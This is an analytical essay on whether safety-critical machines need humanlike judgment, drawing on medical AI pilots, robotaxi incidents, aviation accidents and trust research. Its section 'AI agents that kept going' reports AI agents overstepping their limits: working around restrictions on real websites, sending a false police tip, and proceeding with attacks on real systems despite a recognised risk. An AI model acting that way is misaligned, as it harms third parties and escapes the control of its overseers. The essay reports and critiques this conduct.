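Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind the system, and colleagues had tested it at ten clinics in 2017. They compared its results with specialists' grades of more detailed images of the same eyes, made at a reading centre. The software detected 87.2% of the patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. About 24% of the patients in the trial had more than mild disease. Among 1,000 similar patients, the software would find 209 cases, miss 31, and send 71 people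 to a specialist unnecessarily.

The AI test missed 31 people, but many people with diabetes never have the examination at all. In a 2024 trial, Risa Wolf and colleagues offered 164 young patients either the AI test during a clinic visit or a referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the first group completed an eye examination within six months, compared with 22% of the second group. A test that misses one case in eight will find far more disease than a perfect one that most patients skip. Comparing a machine with a doctor on the same photographs can therefore leave out the machine's main benefit, which is that it is available during a clinic visit.

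Emma Beede and colleagues at Google studied a different eye-screening system in Thai clinics. It rejected 21% of the images as too poor to grade, partly because nurses were taking them in badly lit rooms. The software was right to reject images it couldn't read, but patients then had to travel to see a specialist, some of them unnecessarily. Measuring the system's accuracy in the laboratory had not revealed this problem.

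### Utah's acne prescriptions

On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health announced a pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to new patients. The system can choose only from a short list of creams and gels. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the people the system must turn away or pass to a doctor, including anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

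*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes three stages of supervision. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its decisions each day. After that, doctors check a weekly sample. The state's own description is stricter, requiring two doctors to approve each early prescription independently. It also lets the company advance only if doctors agree with at least 95% of the AI's decisions and the AI has never missed a reason to turn a patient away.

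Nolla reports that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations, so agreement could rise by less than four percentage points. Agreement is also an imperfect measure, since a doctor and a machine can make the same mistake, and automation bias can make doctors agree too readily. A pilot of this size is also too small to reveal rare harms. If 500 patients in a row came to no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3/500, or 1 in 167, by the formula used for road deaths. That rate would be alarming for a driver, but the uncertainty is tolerable here because a bad outcome from an acne cream is usually a rash.

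Utah asks for more evidence as the possible harm gets worse and harder to undo, and it has kept controlled drugs and emergency care out of every pilot so far. A licensed doctor's name goes on every prescription, even if no doctor saw it beforehand, so that a person answers for the machine's decisions. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises unanswered questions about federal law, such as whether the system is a medical device that needed approval first.

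In an earlier pilot, an AI system from the company Doctronic has processed repeat prescriptions in Utah since January 2026. After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But a clinician was still approving every request, so this early result reflects the safety of the system and the clinicians together, not of the system alone. Over the first five months, doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. They would have refused the other 9%. Utah's medical licensing board demanded in April that the pilot stop, but the state kept it going.

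### Fewer crashes without better judgment

People crash for many reasons that have little to do with judgment, such as drinking, falling asleep or glancing at a message. A machine that did none of these things could have an excellent record even if it handled difficult situations badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance, 80 from such lapses and 20 from misjudging difficult situations. A driverless fleet that never lapses but misjudges difficult situations 50% more often would have 30 crashes over the same distance, which is 70% fewer despite its worse judgment.

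This does not weaken the performance claim, which is only about results. A pedestrian benefits equally whether a car stops because it has good judgment or because its software cannot get drunk. On the streets where Waymo operates, the evidence that its cars and their remote assistants injure fewer people than average drivers is about as strong as evidence in road safety gets. Nobody has shown that Waymo's software judges as people do. If it does not, the evidence also refutes the simplest version of the process claim, which is that nothing can drive safely in a city without judging as people do.

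A narrower version of the process claim, that humanlike judgment matters only in cases nobody foresaw, is consistent with every number in Waymo's tables, because such cases are too rare to change an average much. Fleets will meet more of these cases as they grow, so a longer record will help, but mostly by showing which ones the cars handled badly.

A safety record, however long, cannot show whether a system uses judgment. Suppose a car slows beside a parked van and a child runs out from behind it. The car may have slowed because its software represented the possibility of a hidden person, because an engineer wrote a rule about vans, or because human drivers in its training data slowed near vans for their own reasons. In all three cases, the car stops in time and adds the same crash-free mile to its record. To tell these explanations apart, a tester would have to change the scene, perhaps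 by replacing the van with a hedge, and see whether the car still slows down.

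## Accidents and near misses in which judgment was decisive

Investigators with recordings, logs and witnesses can often work out why a person or a machine acted as they did, which a crash rate doesn't show. They can sometimes also estimate what would have happened if somebody had chosen differently.

### A warning of five missiles

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He told them it was a false alarm, and he was right. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds and misidentified it as the flames of rockets.

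The Soviet government never published an investigation, so most of the details come from Petrov. He told David Hoffman of the Washington Post in 1999 that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the system, which was new, and ground radar had detected nothing. He still put his chances of being right at no better than 50 percent.

His point about the number of missiles was good, and invented numbers can show how much it matters. Suppose that on any night the chance of a real attack is 1 in 10,000 and the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 1,000. False alarms are then ten times as common as real attacks, so an alarm has only about a 9% chance of being real. Suppose also that only 1 real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, while false alarms nearly always show just a few. The chance that this alarm is real then falls to about 0.1%.

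A programmer could have built that calculation into the system, but only after somebody had thought about what a real attack would look like. A fixed rule to ignore small attacks would also have been very useful to an enemy who learned of it.

If Petrov really thought the odds were even, prediction alone doesn't explain his decision, and he also had to weigh the risks. Waiting for radar to confirm an attack would have left Soviet leaders some minutes less to respond, but reporting an attack that wasn't happening might have started a war. Nobody knows whether he prevented a war, because he could not launch anything himself and his superiors might also have doubted the warning. Engineers later had the system check its readings against those of another satellite. This rule gave future duty officers better evidence but did not add judgment or another person.

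### Landing on the Hudson

On January 15, 2009, US Airways flight 1549 hit a flock of geese soon after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. About three and a half minutes later, Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed it on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived, five with serious injuries, according to the NTSB's accident report (2010).

The airline's checklist for losing both engines assumed that the aircraft was high enough for the pilots to have plenty of time to restart them. Sullenberger's was at about 2,700 feet, and the pilots got through only about a third of the list. He saw that the procedure did not fit the situation and took its most important step long before the checklist called for it, starting a small generator in the tail that kept the flight computers fully powered.

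He also had to predict whether the aircraft could glide back to a runway. In later simulator tests, pilots who turned back immediately reached a runway in 8 of 15 attempts. When investigators added a 35-second delay to allow for the time a real crew needs to understand what has happened, the simulated aircraft crashed.

If Sullenberger had tried to reach LaGuardia and fallen slightly short, the aircraft would have crashed among the buildings of a crowded city, while the river was long, flat and close. The NTSB concluded that ditching "provided the highest probability that the accident would be survivable". Sullenberger gave up the best possible outcome, landing the aircraft undamaged on a runway, to avoid a substantial risk of the worst.

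Automation and luck both helped Sullenberger land on the Hudson, although the case is often treated as a victory for human judgment over automation. He was so busy that he had trouble keeping to his intended speed on the final approach, and the flight computers protected the aircraft from stalling by limiting how far he could raise the nose. *Survival on the Hudson (Expanded Version)* (Rosenkrans, 2010) reports that investigators accepted that luck played a part. It was daylight, and ferries were close by. The same decision could have been just as sound on a dark night with no boats around and still ended in many deaths.

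The NTSB recommended that manufacturers write a checklist for losing both engines at low altitude. This turned part of what Sullenberger had worked out for himself into a rule for other pilots, who would still have to judge whether they could reach a river.

### Two orders over Überlingen

Late on July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both carried the collision-avoidance system TCAS. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators, reconstructs the last 43 seconds:

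1. With 43 seconds left, the air traffic controller in Zurich told the Tupolev to descend quickly.
2. With 36 seconds left, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's pilot obeyed.
3. With 29 seconds left, the controller repeated the order to the Tupolev, whose crew continued down.
4. With 13 seconds left, the Boeing's crew radioed that they were descending. The controller did not take in the message, because another aircraft was calling him at the same time.
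5. With 8 seconds left, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb faster.

The aircraft collided, and all 71 people on board died.

The Tupolev's crew discussed the conflict. When TCAS first issued an instruction to climb, a copilot who had no assigned duties on that flight pointed it out, and the captain replied, "He is guiding us down," referring to the controller. The captain had urgent orders from a human expert and a conflicting instruction from a machine. He probably didn't realise that TCAS coordinates its advice, so that an order to climb in one cockpit normally comes with an order to descend in the other. If both aircraft had followed this advice at 1,500 feet per minute, they would have moved about 1,000 feet apart vertically in 20 seconds.

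The BFU concluded that the controller's order would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not also reacted. TCAS could also have separated the aircraft on its own. They collided because one crew obeyed the controller while the other obeyed TCAS. A captain with excellent judgment about flying could still have chosen wrongly, because the right choice depended on what the other pilot would do.

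The company that ran air traffic control had also made the controller's job harder. He was working alone at two screens while a colleague rested, a practice the company's managers had allowed for years. Technicians had switched off the main telephone lines and a visual collision warning, and he did not know the warning was off. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the crash but could not get through by phone.

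Albright (2012) recounts an earlier warning, in January 2001, when two Japanese airliners carrying 677 people nearly collided in almost the same way. He points out that under American rules, pilots were to follow TCAS over a controller, while international rules did not cover conflicts between the two. The Tupolev's manuals were contradictory, with one passage banning manoeuvres against TCAS and another describing air traffic control as the basic means of avoiding collisions.

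BFU asked for an international rule in October 2002, three months after the crash. The version now in force in Britain, UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow the system's advice even when a controller disagrees, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports such advice, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the conflict is over. The rule takes a decision away from two trained people because their separate judgments could cancel each other out. Investigators also wanted more staff and better training, including at least two controllers on duty in Zurich at all times and simulator practice with TCAS.

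Some pilots still didn't follow the rule after it was written. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined pilots' responses to 1,176 pieces of TCAS advice, using a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace that covered nine million flight hours. In their article on the study, Drozdowski and Michalski report that pilots followed only 38% of the advice and ignored or did the opposite of 58%.

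The 38% is partly a result of measuring too early. Pilots get five seconds to react, and levelling out or starting a proper descent takes about three more, so a pilot who responded correctly might narrowly fail a test at eight seconds. The results were much better at twelve seconds, but pilots still flew almost a third of the advice incorrectly. The study didn't examine why. EASA, the European aviation regulator, warned that some crews might read their manuals as allowing them to ignore the advice if they thought they could see they were safe. Airbus now offers a function that helps crews follow the advice through the autopilot, which leaves even less to the pilot.

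### A robotaxi that pulled over

On October 2, 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

According to Fortune (2024), the car's software had detected a person but wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. Pulling over after a minor side impact is sensible because it gets the car out of traffic, but it was the wrong thing to do with a person under the car. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that engineers at Exponent, a consultancy hired by Cruise, found that the car could not have predicted the accident. The Cruise car's sensors detected the Nissan hitting the woman, but the Cruise car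 had barely slowed by the time it hit her too.

A human driver might well have hit the woman too. But almost anyone who had just seen a person disappear in front of the car would have stayed put and got out to look. The software had lost track of her and had no working way to infer that she must still be somewhere. It failed at two kinds of judgment, assessing the situation and recognizing that a rule didn't fit the case.

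According to Cruise's recall notice, the software commanded the car to pull over. Remote staff had little chance to prevent it, since even at walking pace a car covers 20 feet in about five seconds. Their absence from that decision mattered more than anything they did. Cruise could have required a person to check the cameras before any car that had hit someone moved again. A stopped car can usually wait safely, so the objection to making a machine wait for permission is much weaker here than it is halfway through a left turn.

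People at Cruise then failed in the remaining sense of judgment, being answerable for what had happened. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated their conduct, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a California regulator. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. Staff who met officials that day planned to let a 45-second video "speak for itself" and did not mention the dragging aloud. In three of the meetings, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. The investigators thought Cruise's leaders had been fixated on correcting news stories that blamed their car for the original collision.

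Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former Cruise workers but none of the officials. Bryant Walker Smith (2024), a law professor, pointed out that Cruise's owner, General Motors, was a client of the firm, and that the report did not cover GM's internal discussions. Given that relationship, the findings that embarrass Cruise are probably reliable, but the report's claim that staff meant to be open deserves more caution.

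California suspended Cruise's permit, and the company changed the software so that its cars would stay still after a crash like this one. The new rule will also have exceptions. For instance, a car that stops on a railway crossing after hitting someone can't safely stay there.

### Thousands of dark traffic lights

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes how some of Waymo's cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing. Turing had used a faulty traffic light to argue that no rulebook covers everything, but Waymo's engineers had written a rule for this fault, which was that the cars should treat a dark signal as a four-way stop.

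Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains why the rule wasn't enough. The cars sometimes asked for confirmation before crossing a dark junction, a precaution from the early days of the service. IoT Insider reports that these requests went to human support teams. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars asked for help at once that the requests backed up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

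This can happen quickly. Suppose 20 assistants each take 30 seconds to answer a question, so together they can answer 40 a minute. They can easily handle 20 questions a minute, but if 60 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait another five minutes. An arrangement that works well during a small power cut can therefore fail in a large one, even if every car and assistant works exactly as before.

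The software could apparently handle most of these junctions, but it was less reliable at detecting when it needed help, and the people who designed the checks had not planned for thousands of traffic signals going dark at once. Waymo's managers did use judgment later that day, when they suspended the service and had the cars park after officials asked residents to stay off the roads.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, with less human involvement. This is reasonable if most of the cars' requests for help came from excessive caution, but Waymo did not publish how often the assistants had told a car not to go. If they had stopped even a few cars from pulling out in front of someone, removing the checks would add a risk of collisions that measures of congestion wouldn't show.

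### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop sign extended, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, somebody in Atlanta filmed a Waymo driving around such a bus. Waymo said the bus had partly blocked a driveway the car was leaving, and that the lights and sign were not visible from there. Federal regulators opened an inquiry in October.

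The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 cases of Waymo cars passing a bus since the start of the school year. At least five happened after Waymo updated its software to fix the problem. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December, but the district recorded further cases in January 2026, and the NTSB began its own investigation.

These situations were ordinary, since buses stop for children every school day, and the law leaves drivers almost no discretion. The difficulty was in telling that the rule applied to the case at hand, which is the problem Kant described. A car that has learned to pass stopped lorries must never pass a bus that has stopped for children, so it needs to recognise one from any angle, even when part of the bus is hidden.

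Remote staff did not always help. In one January case, the car stopped and prompted a human assistant to check whether the school bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. A better rule might be for the car to stay behind a school bus until it detects that the signals are off, whatever an assistant answers, though this would cause some needless delay.

State school transport officials have estimated that human drivers illegally pass school buses tens of millions of times a year, so nineteen cases in one city don't show that Waymo's cars are worse. The cases after the update are more troubling. Austin's school police said that about 98% of drivers who receive one ticket for this never receive another, while Waymo's cars kept repeating the offence. The comparison is a little unfair, since one person meets far fewer buses than a fleet does. But because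 the cars share software, correcting a mistake across the fleet should be easier than correcting it among a city's separate drivers, and Waymo went months without doing so.

### AI agents that kept going

AI agents that don't control vehicles can also act outside their instructions. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on October 9, 2026, describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most of the cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

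In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, Fortune reported. The site marked it as spam. Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal, but the police called the two months it took to detect and report the tip "unacceptable".

One explanation is that Claude thought it was in a simulation, where a false tip would harm nobody. Anthropic tested this explanation on an earlier, separate set of incidents, in which Claude had attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Researchers edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the setting was real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was now more likely and still went ahead. In that case, at least, the model gave too little weight to a risk it had recognised, so a bad prediction does not fully explain the failure.

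Working around a restriction can be good judgment. People admire Sullenberger for not following his checklist in order, but he was the captain, had authority over the aircraft, and had no time to ask in the emergency. Claude had no authority over the websites and could easily have stopped to ask. An agent that departs from a rule needs to judge both whether the rule fits and whether the decision is its own to make.

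Anthropic's immediate response was to cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. Like the fence around a driverless metro, this kept the machine away from situations it might handle badly, without improving its judgment or adding human oversight. The restriction works well for tests, but an agent that customers use to book flights or file forms needs the internet.

### What case reports can prove

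One well-documented case can refute a claim that something never happens. Überlingen shows that letting a person overrule a machine is not always safer, and the Hudson landing shows that pilots sometimes need to do more than follow procedures. Neither shows how often people or machines get such decisions right. A detailed report can also explain how a failure happened, and that explanation is often all engineers need to prevent a repeat.

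Most of the fixes in these cases were rules or technical limits, partly because investigators know which fact everybody missed when they write their recommendations, so a rule about that fact seems like the obvious answer. It is also easier to check that a company has changed a rule than that its staff or software now have better judgment. Such rules protect well against a repeat of the same accident but much less against a different one, unless they cover a whole class of cases, as the rule about TCAS does.

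Blunders are also more likely than rescues to become public. Suppose, with invented numbers, that operators' overrides of a machine prevent 100 accidents and cause 20. Investigators study all 20 accidents, but only 2 of the rescues become public. The published cases would then include ten times as many blunders as rescues, even though rescues were actually five times as common. Petrov's story stayed secret for years and would probably never have come out if the Soviet Union had survived.

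The radar study of TCAS avoided this problem by counting every piece of advice that lasted long enough for a pilot to respond, including on flights where nothing went wrong. AI companies could do something similar, since they can log what their agents do. Claude worked around restrictions in most of the cases that Anthropic reported, but those were cases in which something had gone wrong. When Claude met a restriction and stopped, there was usually no incident to report, so the reported cases are little guide to how often it stops. To measure that, Anthropic would also have to count the restrictions that Claude respected.

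## Whether people trust machines that do not judge as they do

Most people will never read a table of crash rates or an accident report, but they still decide whether to get into a driverless car and whom to blame when one hits somebody. This leads to a practical argument for the process claim:

1. A safety-critical machine does little good unless people are willing to rely on it.
2. People are willing to rely only on machines that judge as they do.
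3. Designers must therefore give such machines humanlike judgment.

The first premise is mostly true, although a pilot who has passed out depends on the F-16's recovery system whether he trusts it or not. The second is a claim about psychology, and researchers have tested parts of it.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is how people feel and act towards a machine, whereas a machine is trustworthy if people have good grounds for relying on it. Passengers may be afraid of a driverless taxi with an excellent record, or trust a badly designed one because they like it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that more trust is a poor goal in itself, because people should trust what is trustworthy and distrust what isn't.

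Making a machine seem more human can increase people's trust in it without making it safer. In a simulator experiment published in 2014, Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley gave a self-driving car a name, a gender and a voice. People trusted it more than a car that drove the same way but lacked these features. If humanlike features are enough to win trust, a manufacturer could meet the argument's demand by adding a pleasant voice, without changing the driving software. So even if the second premise were true, it would show only what people will accept, which may not keep them safe.

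### Seeing a machine make mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested whether people would bet money on a statistical model or on human judgment. In their first study, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They saw eight facts about each former student, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how well the student had done compared with classmates. Some people first made 15 practice predictions, some watched the model make them, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay in another round of ten.

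Choosing the model would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own predictions, but people who had watched it work were less likely to choose it. On a scale from 1 to 5, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 among people with no practice and 2.63 among those who had seen both the model's predictions and their own. People's confidence in their own predictions hardly differed between the two groups (2.70 and 2.66), although they made larger mistakes than the model did.

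Across all five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, even these people were clearly less likely to bet on the model than people who had never seen its predictions.

These findings are weak evidence that people trust only what judges as they do. People who had not watched the model make forecasts were more confident in it than in human forecasts, although it was obviously a formula. People lost confidence in it when they saw its mistakes. They also seemed more willing to choose the model over a stranger than over themselves, so some of the aversion may come from trust in their own judgment more than in human judgment generally.

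Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people can prefer a machine's advice. Participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise the estimate. They moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. These participants hadn't watched the algorithm fail, which probably explains much of the difference from Dietvorst's results. The topic also matters, as Logg and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people relied on friends over recommendation software for books, films and jokes.

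The size of the mistakes people see also matters. In the experiments in *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, the aversion disappeared as the AI's reported error got smaller or the human forecaster's got larger. People may therefore judge machines harshly and still respond to the machines' performance.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people are more willing to use an algorithm if they can adjust its answers, even only slightly. The bail studies suggest that such adjustments often make the answers worse. A designer who wanted only to increase trust might therefore add a control that reduced safety.

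### Gambling on a perfect answer

Some of the resistance may persist no matter how good machines become. In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) ran nine studies with 4,820 people and found that the less predictable a task was, the less willing people were to use even the best possible algorithm. They attribute this to people caring much more about the difference between a perfect answer and a slightly wrong one than about the difference between a bad answer and a very bad one.

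People can prefer the worse forecaster if their disappointment grows more slowly than the error. Suppose, using invented numbers, that disappointment equals the square root of the error. An algorithm that is always wrong by 9 units always causes a disappointment of 3. A person who is exactly right half the time and wrong by 25 units the other half causes an average disappointment of 2.5. People would choose the person, even though the person's average error is 12.5 units and the algorithm's is 9.

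In safety-critical work, harm often grows faster than the error. If harm grows with the square of the error, the algorithm's average harm is 81 and the person's is 312.5. Preferring occasional brilliance is then a dangerous choice as well as a poor one.

People also seem to judge an algorithm by whether it meets their goals rather than by whether it does better than the alternative. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes a study in which people stuck with human forecasts even though they believed the algorithm would do better, because they had learned that it usually missed their performance goal.

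Dietvorst and Bharti thought their findings might help explain why many Americans didn't want to ride in self-driving cars. Driving may be a weaker example than investing, though, because a passenger nearly always arrives unhurt, whoever is driving, while an investor almost never gets a perfect result. On their theory, people should be more willing to accept a machine when a perfect result is that likely.

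### Moral decisions

The best evidence that resemblance matters comes from research on moral decisions. In nine studies, reported in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray found that people disliked machines making such decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, partly because they thought machines could neither fully think nor feel. People objected even when the decisions turned out well.

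Bigman and Gray also looked for ways to reduce the aversion, including limiting the machine to giving advice. But people can distrust a machine's moral advice too. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett found across four studies with 2,604 people that people expect an AI adviser to be more utilitarian, meaning more willing to harm one person for the greater good, and that they distrust advisers who reason this way.

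These findings fit the objection to autonomous weapons well, since deciding whom to kill is a moral decision on almost any view. They apply less clearly to a car following a lane. Julian De Freitas and colleagues, whose argument appears in the Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future*, point out that driving instructors teach people to avoid harming anyone, not whom to kill in an unavoidable crash. They think engineers should give cars the same goal. A passenger may not think of the car as making moral decisions until a survey describes it that way.

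The aversion can still be reasonable, because someone may want the person who decides about their life to be able to care about it. But this preference is about who decides, so it is closer to the human-decider claim than to a prediction that the machine will do worse.

### Judges and the driverless taxi

People's attitudes could also affect what courts make companies pay. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) gave short written cases to 967 judges, most from the United States. A taxi had hit a pedestrian after glare from a mirrored building fooled either a human driver or a driverless car's sensors. The judges read that the same company owned both kinds of taxi and that their accident rates were similar.

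In the first study, the pedestrian had been jaywalking and looking at her phone. The judges put 52% of the fault on the taxi in the driverless case and 43% on the driver in the human-driver case. She could recover nothing if she was more than half to blame. In the driverless case, 67% of the judges would have awarded her something, compared with 51% in the human-driver case.

In the second study, the company had accepted full liability, and the judges only had to set damages for the pedestrian's pain and suffering. They awarded an average of $330,000 when the taxi was driverless and $256,000 when a human drove it. The median was $100,000 in both cases. The average was higher in the driverless case because fewer judges awarded nothing and somewhat more awarded at least a million dollars. Over a fifth of the judges gave no figure, often because they wanted more information.

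The difference in fault has a reasonable defence. A person dazzled for a moment has no time to think, while engineers have months to consider glare and test for it. Rachlinski and Wistrich acknowledge this explanation. The difference in damages is harder to defend because the injury was identical.

Lack of humanlike judgment may not be the reason for either result. Some judges in the first study each read about a human driver called Brad, DeShawn or Bonnie. They assigned Brad 39% of the fault, DeShawn 43% and Bonnie 47%. Bonnie's figure wasn't reliably different from the machine's, though she presumably had ordinary human judgment. Other research that Rachlinski and Wistrich review found that when a car crashes while a person and a machine share control, people often blame the person more. People may simply expect more of machines.

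Rachlinski and Wistrich worry that such attitudes could slow the adoption of safer cars. A rough calculation suggests that a bias of this size wouldn't cancel the savings from a large improvement in safety. If a fleet had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, as Waymo reports, and paid 29% more for each, it would pay about 23% as much as they do in total (0.18 × 1.29). The bias would matter much more for a fleet only slightly safer than people.

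### What the British public wants

Promised safety has a large effect on whether people say they would use a driverless car. DG Cities, a British consultancy, surveyed 1,000 people in December 2024 and asked them to compare an automated vehicle with a competent and careful human driver. Suraci, in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, reports how many would use it:

| Safety of the vehicle | Would use it |
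|---|---|
| Slightly less safe than the driver | 3.7% |
| As safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | About 75% |

Willingness rose about twentyfold across these descriptions, although none of them described the vehicle as thinking more like a person. But the survey asked people to imagine that the safety level was known, whereas a real passenger has to decide whether to believe it. People also underestimate the road casualties with which they are asked to compare the vehicle's safety. Their average guess for the number of people killed or seriously injured on British roads in 2023 was 11,402, and the official figure was 29,711.

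The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) suggests that information and discussion might persuade more people to accept a safety standard for automated vehicles. The consultancies DG Cities and Reed Mobility held six workshops for the department in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with separate groups for drivers and non-drivers. The 84 participants questioned an expert and discussed casualty figures and driving scenarios. The share of those surveyed who thought that "careful and competent" was a reasonable standard rose from 37.9% before the workshops to 72.6% afterwards.

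Part of that rise came from participants learning what the phrase meant. They accepted the standard once they understood that it was higher than average driving, which was not clear from the wording alone. The sample was also too small to represent the country.

Many participants did want something like human judgment, and mentioned common sense, intuition and the "human touch". But they disagreed about what it required. Norfolk drivers wanted the car to cross road markings when a safe manoeuvre required it, while non-drivers there wanted it to follow the Highway Code except to avoid an accident. A car that passed the stopped lorry would satisfy the first group and worry the second, so a designer who tried to earn trust by copying human judgment would first have to choose which group's judgment to copy.

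When the researchers asked which single kind of evidence would best convince them that a vehicle was safe, few participants chose an account of how it works:

| Evidence trusted most | People |
|---|---|
| Independent certification or audit | 35 |
| Real-world safety results | 16 |
| Comparison with a careful and competent driver | 11 |
| Performance in rare or difficult situations | 8 |
| Clear explanation of how the system works | 6 |
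| Experience from trials | 6 |
| None of these | 2 |

One Leicester driver liked that automated vehicles judge differently from humans, and was ready to get into one straight away because "a computer is far more intelligent than a human".

### Familiarity and someone to answer

Trust also tends to grow with experience. In a British trial described in Intertraffic's *Over half in UK not ready for autonomous vehicles*, the share of participants who thought automated vehicles would be safer than human-driven ones rose from 68.3% before the demonstrations to 83.6% after them. In an older study in Berlin, nearly 90% of people who rode an automated shuttle were at most slightly worried about their safety, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Almost 90 percent of automated shuttle bus riders surveyed* (2019). People who volunteer for such rides may already be less nervous than others.

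San Francisco is a better test, because its residents live with robotaxis whether they ride in them or not. Polls by GrowSF, a local political group, found that support for robotaxis rose from 44% of voters in September 2023 to about two-thirds in July 2025. In that time, residents got used to the cars, Cruise left the streets after its crash, and Waymo built its safety record. The polls can't separate the effects of these changes.

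The trials seem to contradict Dietvorst's finding that watching a machine work reduces trust, but the difference may be in how often people see the machine fail. The admissions model missed by about 23 percentile points on average, so nearly every prediction looked wrong. Passengers in a driverless car usually reach their destination, and they see each uneventful ride as a success.

Residents who don't ride in self-driving cars may hear mostly about failures, because the news covers crashes rather than ordinary journeys. Rachlinski and Wistrich quote the observation that every major news organisation covered the first death involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, which was not true of any of the other 40,200 American road deaths that year.

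Deaths are so rare per mile that uneventful rides are weak evidence of a car's safety. Familiarity can therefore make people trust a dangerous car as easily as a safe one, which is a good reason to ask for certification as well.

The workshops suggest that people want somebody independent to vouch for the machine. Participants distrusted information from manufacturers, who they thought had a commercial interest in rapid deployment, and preferred government bodies to do the checking. In other DG Cities research, only 30% of people trusted manufacturers to assess themselves, according to Electronic Specifier's *Drivers lack proper ADAS understanding with new purchases*. Workshop participants also wanted someone to answer for the machine once it was in use. They expected checks to continue after deployment, and Leicester drivers asked what would happen after an accident.

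The evidence therefore supports only a narrow version of the second premise. People seem reluctant to let machines make decisions that people regard as moral, and for those decisions it probably matters whether the machine judges as they do. For ordinary driving, promised safety, uneventful experience and independent checks can each lead people to trust a machine that judges differently. No study here compared all of these influences directly, so their relative strength is uncertain.

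### Being predictable to other people

Whether a machine judges as people do could still matter for safety itself. Road users predict what others will do, often by imagining what they would do in the other's place. If a machine decides on some other basis, those predictions will sometimes fail. A car could then cause a crash by doing something that would have been safe on an empty road.

Surprise has a measurable cost. Suppose that two cars are travelling at 15 metres per second, about 34 miles an hour, and that both can brake equally hard. To avoid a collision when the front car brakes, the gap between them must be at least

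speed × the rear driver's reaction time.

A driver who half expects the front car to brake might react in 0.8 seconds and need 12 metres. One who sees no reason for it to brake might take 1.5 seconds and need 22.5 metres. With 18 metres between the cars, only the first driver stops in time. This difference may partly explain Waymo's smaller advantage in front-to-rear crashes.

The British government accepts in *Automated vehicles* that driving that looks and feels different from a human's may bring new risks in mixed traffic. People in the workshops had similar concerns, and wanted automated cars to avoid sudden braking, join roundabouts without hesitating, and understand hand signals and flashed headlights. Some Norfolk drivers feared that a car that followed every rule rigidly would frustrate the people behind it into doing something unsafe. Rachlinski and Wistrich cite some evidence for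 this, a survey which found that slow driving makes people angrier when a robot does it.

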